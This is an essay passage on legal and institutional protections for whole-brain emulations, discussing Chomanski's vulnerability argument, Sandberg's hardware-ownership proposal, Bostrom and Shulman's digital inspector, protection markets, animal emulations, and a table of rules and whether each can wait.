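A law that protects emulations will do little for them if nobody can enforce it inside a computer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system running an emulation can erase or change her. She may have no control over the hardware she needs to survive, and someone could copy her without her knowing. An administrator with the right password could overpower thousands of emulations in an afternoon, far more than the number of humans a kidnapper could overpower in that time.

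Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that an invading army that massacres a human population destroys much of the economy it hoped to seize, whereas a hacker who replaces a population of digital minds can keep using the computers. Attacks may therefore be more tempting. Copies of the same person also share weaknesses, so someone who steals one copy can experiment on her in private until he finds a threat or argument that makes her give in, and then use it on the others.

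In the passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg's remedy is strict privacy for emulations and "legal protection or ownership of the hardware on which they are running". He regards the hardware as, in a sense, their bodies. He also suggests encrypting emulations as they run or using tamper-resistant hardware.

A law requiring companies to give every emulation the machine she runs on would be expensive to follow at first. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 processors, which would cost $280 million at an assumed price of $20,000 each. At that price, few companies would start an emulation casually, which may be an argument for the law. But the emulation would also need electricity, cooling and a building, and whoever supplied these could still switch her off. If she had borrowed money to buy the processors, the lender could repossess them.

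Secure renting might protect an emulation better than owning the hardware she runs on. The law already stops landlords from evicting tenants without notice, and it could forbid a data centre to stop an emulation before she had moved elsewhere. Renting would also suit emulations who share processors or change their speed, and it would cost much less than owning. An emulation who can't pay her rent would still need help, as a human facing eviction does.

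Secret copying may be easier to catch than Sandberg fears, at least for a while. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so an emulation's file that used ten bytes for each would take up 1,000 terabytes. Sending that over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take more than nine days, long enough for a careful operator to notice. But a thief inside the building could carry it out on a few dozen large disks, and both methods will get easier as technology improves.

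Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report any crime, and then discard all memory of the visit. The inspector's source code could be public so anyone could check how it works.

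An emulation would be a poor choice of inspector. Discarding her memory of each inspection would mean ending a copy or returning her to an earlier state, so inspectors would need protection too. Publishing her code would let anyone run her. An unconscious program would avoid both problems, but it would have to recognise an abused emulation without understanding her as another person might. The encryption that Sandberg recommends for keeping intruders out would also help a cruel owner hide an emulation from any inspector, unless the emulation herself held the key.

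### Balthasar and the genie

Chomanski's main concern is that emulations would be extremely vulnerable. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree. She becomes less vulnerable if more people can independently supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse.

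An emulation in her maker's data centre is extremely vulnerable by this measure, because one company supplies the computing she needs to exist. Adults who fly also depend on the pilot to stay alive, but they choose to board and the flight soon ends. Chomanski thinks imposing such dependence on an adult for life is bad for her, other things being equal.

To test whether it is also wrong, Chomanski imagines a man, Balthasar, in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. It would also implant a device that only Balthasar controls, which can change the child's personality, intelligence or mood, or kill her at the press of a button. Everyone in this world, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar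 to accept it, because nobody will abuse the device.

Chomanski next moves Balthasar to a world where people are selfish and often enjoy cruelty. Making or accepting the offer there would clearly be wrong. Laws wouldn't help, because the officials overseeing Balthasar would be as cruel as he was. The real world lies between these two worlds. Chomanski concludes that whether creating emulations is permissible depends largely on how others can be expected to use their power over them, and therefore on institutions as much as on the makers' characters.

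The example of the just world supports a stronger rule than Chomanski draws from it. A person may be unfree if someone else could rearrange her mind at will, even if he never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. A perfectly just Balthasar would probably see this and give the child the controls when she grew up. An emulation of an adult is already grown up when she wakes, so her maker should hand over control of her file and her surroundings as soon as she can manage them safely.

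### Licences and review boards

Chomanski doubts that a central authority would do a good job of licensing the makers of emulations, inspecting them and punishing those who abuse their power. Philosophers have proposed licences for parents, and critics reply that these would be granted on political grounds rather than on evidence about good parenting. Licences to make emulations could be very valuable, so companies would have a strong incentive to influence whoever issued them.

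Child protection is the closest existing model for inspecting how emulations are treated, but Chomanski cites research that found no effect of compulsory reporting and official investigations on children's wellbeing. Children also have parents who usually love them, whereas a company may feel nothing for its emulations. The review boards that approve experiments on humans could also cover emulations, but according to Chomanski, researchers have no workable way to measure whether these boards protect anyone.

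Chomanski makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal. He asks why, if ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations, we should trust the ordinary people who would enforce emulations' property rights. In republican political philosophy, citizens keep officials honest by challenging their decisions. Chomanski replies that most voters know little about even basic policy and are unlikely to investigate how a government treats minds in a data centre.

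Chomanski's conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Studies of child protection are hard to interpret because investigators visit families that are already in trouble. The lack of a good measure of how well review boards work doesn't show that they fail. The United States made them compulsory for much research in the 1970s, after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades. It would be much harder to run such a study openly today. He also judges public institutions by their records, but we can't compare them with his alternative because it hasn't been tried.

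### Competing protectors

His alternative is to let emulations buy protection. Emulations who earned money would presumably pay to be safe, so firms would compete to guard them cheaply and well. Firms would also have a reason to look for neglected emulations, since each would be a potential customer. An emulation unhappy with her protector could switch to another, and the system would not depend on anyone being unusually kind. People who expected to survive a scan could sign up before it.

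Chomanski also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship. Countries would then compete to offer them good conditions in return for taxes. He presents both ideas as sketches that still need many details.

An emulation can hire a protector only if she can contact one. A company that controls everything she sees could stop her from learning that protectors exist, or could pose as one. Protection agencies might search for hidden laboratories, for instance by monitoring energy use. If each of the 14,000 processors in the Fudan simulation drew half a kilowatt, together they would use seven megawatts, which a power company would notice. But an ordinary data centre can use as much, so somebody with legal authority would have to inspect the site to find out what the processors were doing.

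Leaving is also harder for an emulation than for a human, because an emulation moves when someone copies her file to another computer and deletes it from the first. If her old host keeps the file, one copy of her has escaped but another is still there. The right to leave therefore depends on a rule against secret copies. Competing protectors can enforce that rule only if every host has to let them check for copies, including hosts who aren't their customers.

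Some emulations couldn't pay for protection, because Hanson expects competition to push most wages close to the cost of running an emulation. Suppose running one costs $10 an hour, wages are $10 and protection costs 50 cents. An emulation who bought protection would have to charge $10.50 and would lose her job to one who went without. If the law made everyone buy it, wages would settle at $10.50 and clients would bear the cost. Drivers in many countries have to buy insurance from competing companies for a similar reason. Such a law would keep the competition Chomanski wants, but a government would have to enforce it.

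A compulsory fee still doesn't protect emulations who have no income. An early emulation might wake too confused to work or to compare contracts, and a copy who runs for only an hour could spend much of it choosing a protector. The maker should therefore pay for each emulation's protection from the moment she wakes until she can support herself. The contract should name her as the person the protector serves, so that the protector isn't working for the maker it is supposed to watch.

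Free choice of citizenship has a similar weakness, because the company decides where to wake an emulation before she can choose a country. Shipowners similarly often register their vessels in countries with light rules, and the sailors have little say. Chomanski concedes in a footnote that countries might compete for research by narrowing the definition of abuse, and says he isn't sure how to prevent it. Countries that compete for taxes would also prefer productive emulations to damaged ones. A treaty could set minimum standards and require every country to let emulations leave, but it would again need governments to act together.

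### Animals that cannot hire anyone

Chomanski admits that his market would not protect emulated animals, since a mouse can't sign a contract or apply for citizenship. He imagines a genie offering to place stray kittens and puppies with willing families when they would otherwise die before they could feel anything. As with Balthasar, accepting the offer is fine in a just world but wrong in a cruel one, and which kind the real world is depends on its institutions.

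Existing animal law sets a discouraging precedent. The American Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice most often used in research, and some scholars say the authorities don't enforce it enough. The first emulated mammal will probably be a mouse, so a law that copied the act's definitions would exclude it too.

Chomanski suggests letting anyone sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but they might also profit from letting it continue until the damages were larger. He proposes liability insurance as a check, since an insurer liable for the damages would want to prevent the abuse. His approach is better than the protection market for any emulation who can't act for herself, including a human emulation who wakes with brain damage. It would work best if the court spent the rest of the damages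 on her care and if the law penalised people who knew of abuse and waited to report it.

Paid informers would still need to see what happens inside the computer. A laboratory could make this easier by keeping a log it can't alter of what it does to each emulated animal. Outsiders could then check the log against the rules for living mice.

### Which rules can wait

The table compares six possible rules with the five positions on emulations. Few writers have discussed all the rules, so many entries are inferences from the writers' principles. "Servants" here means only the view that emulations are property, because people who see emulations as free workers would accept more of the rules.

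| Rule | Servants | Rulers or successors | Continued lives | New people | No creation, or no personhood | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to scanning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone scans at all | No |
| No secret copies | Yes, as theft from the owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Archiving before deletion | Only if it is cheap | By agreement | Yes | Yes, unless she asks for deletion | Divided | No |
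| Hardware ownership | No | If she buys it | Yes | Yes, or secure renting | Not without personhood | Yes, if renting is secure |
| Voting | No | Undecided | Yes, but copies may share a vote | Yes, with limits on copying | No | Yes, while emulations are few |
| Limits on copying | No | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Yes, if fair to humans too | Yes | No |

Everyone can accept a requirement of consent to scanning, because the person scanned is a biological human who already has rights. The consent needs to be specific, so the form should ask how many copies the person would accept, for what purposes, and whether anyone may edit the copies. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without its consent, and the same should apply to emulations.

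A ban on secret copies has nearly as much support, though for different reasons. Owners want to stop theft, emulations want to know where they are, and governments can't enforce any limit on numbers without a count. A public register could record who holds each stored file and how many copies are running. Owners would probably accept the register more readily than the inspections needed to check it. Thieves could also use the register to find files, so it should publish totals and keep locations secret.

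People who want nobody to create emulations disagree about archiving them. Some fear for the emulations and may worry that a stored file gives someone another chance to hurt the emulation, while others fear losing control and may prefer a stored emulation to a running one. A rule requiring archiving instead of deletion has to come early, because deletion is final, but a legislature can still allow people to delete archived files later.

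Limits on copying will cause the most conflict, because a company that sells the work of copies will want as many as it can find buyers for. It is safer to start with a strict limit, which a legislature can raise within a year. If it lowers a loose limit later, people whom the new limit would have prevented will already exist. A strict limit also gives a country time to decide how emulations should vote. If there are a hundred emulations among ten million voters, giving each a full vote will hardly ever change a result, so the country can see how they live before it designs a more complicated system.

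No country can do all this alone. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if the most ethical countries or companies restrict themselves too much, they may fall behind and lose their influence. Bostrom and Shulman therefore prefer that several act together. Joint action on emulation may be easier than expected, because few countries could afford the first human scan. Those countries could agree to make funding for the scan conditional on the most urgent rules.

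Organisations can take smaller steps without a treaty. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that the largest AI organisations each make somebody responsible for considering the interests of digital minds, even as part of another job. A laboratory that emulates animals could do the same now. Organisations that preserve brains could start with their consent forms, because some customers who sign this year will die before any legislature discusses emulation.
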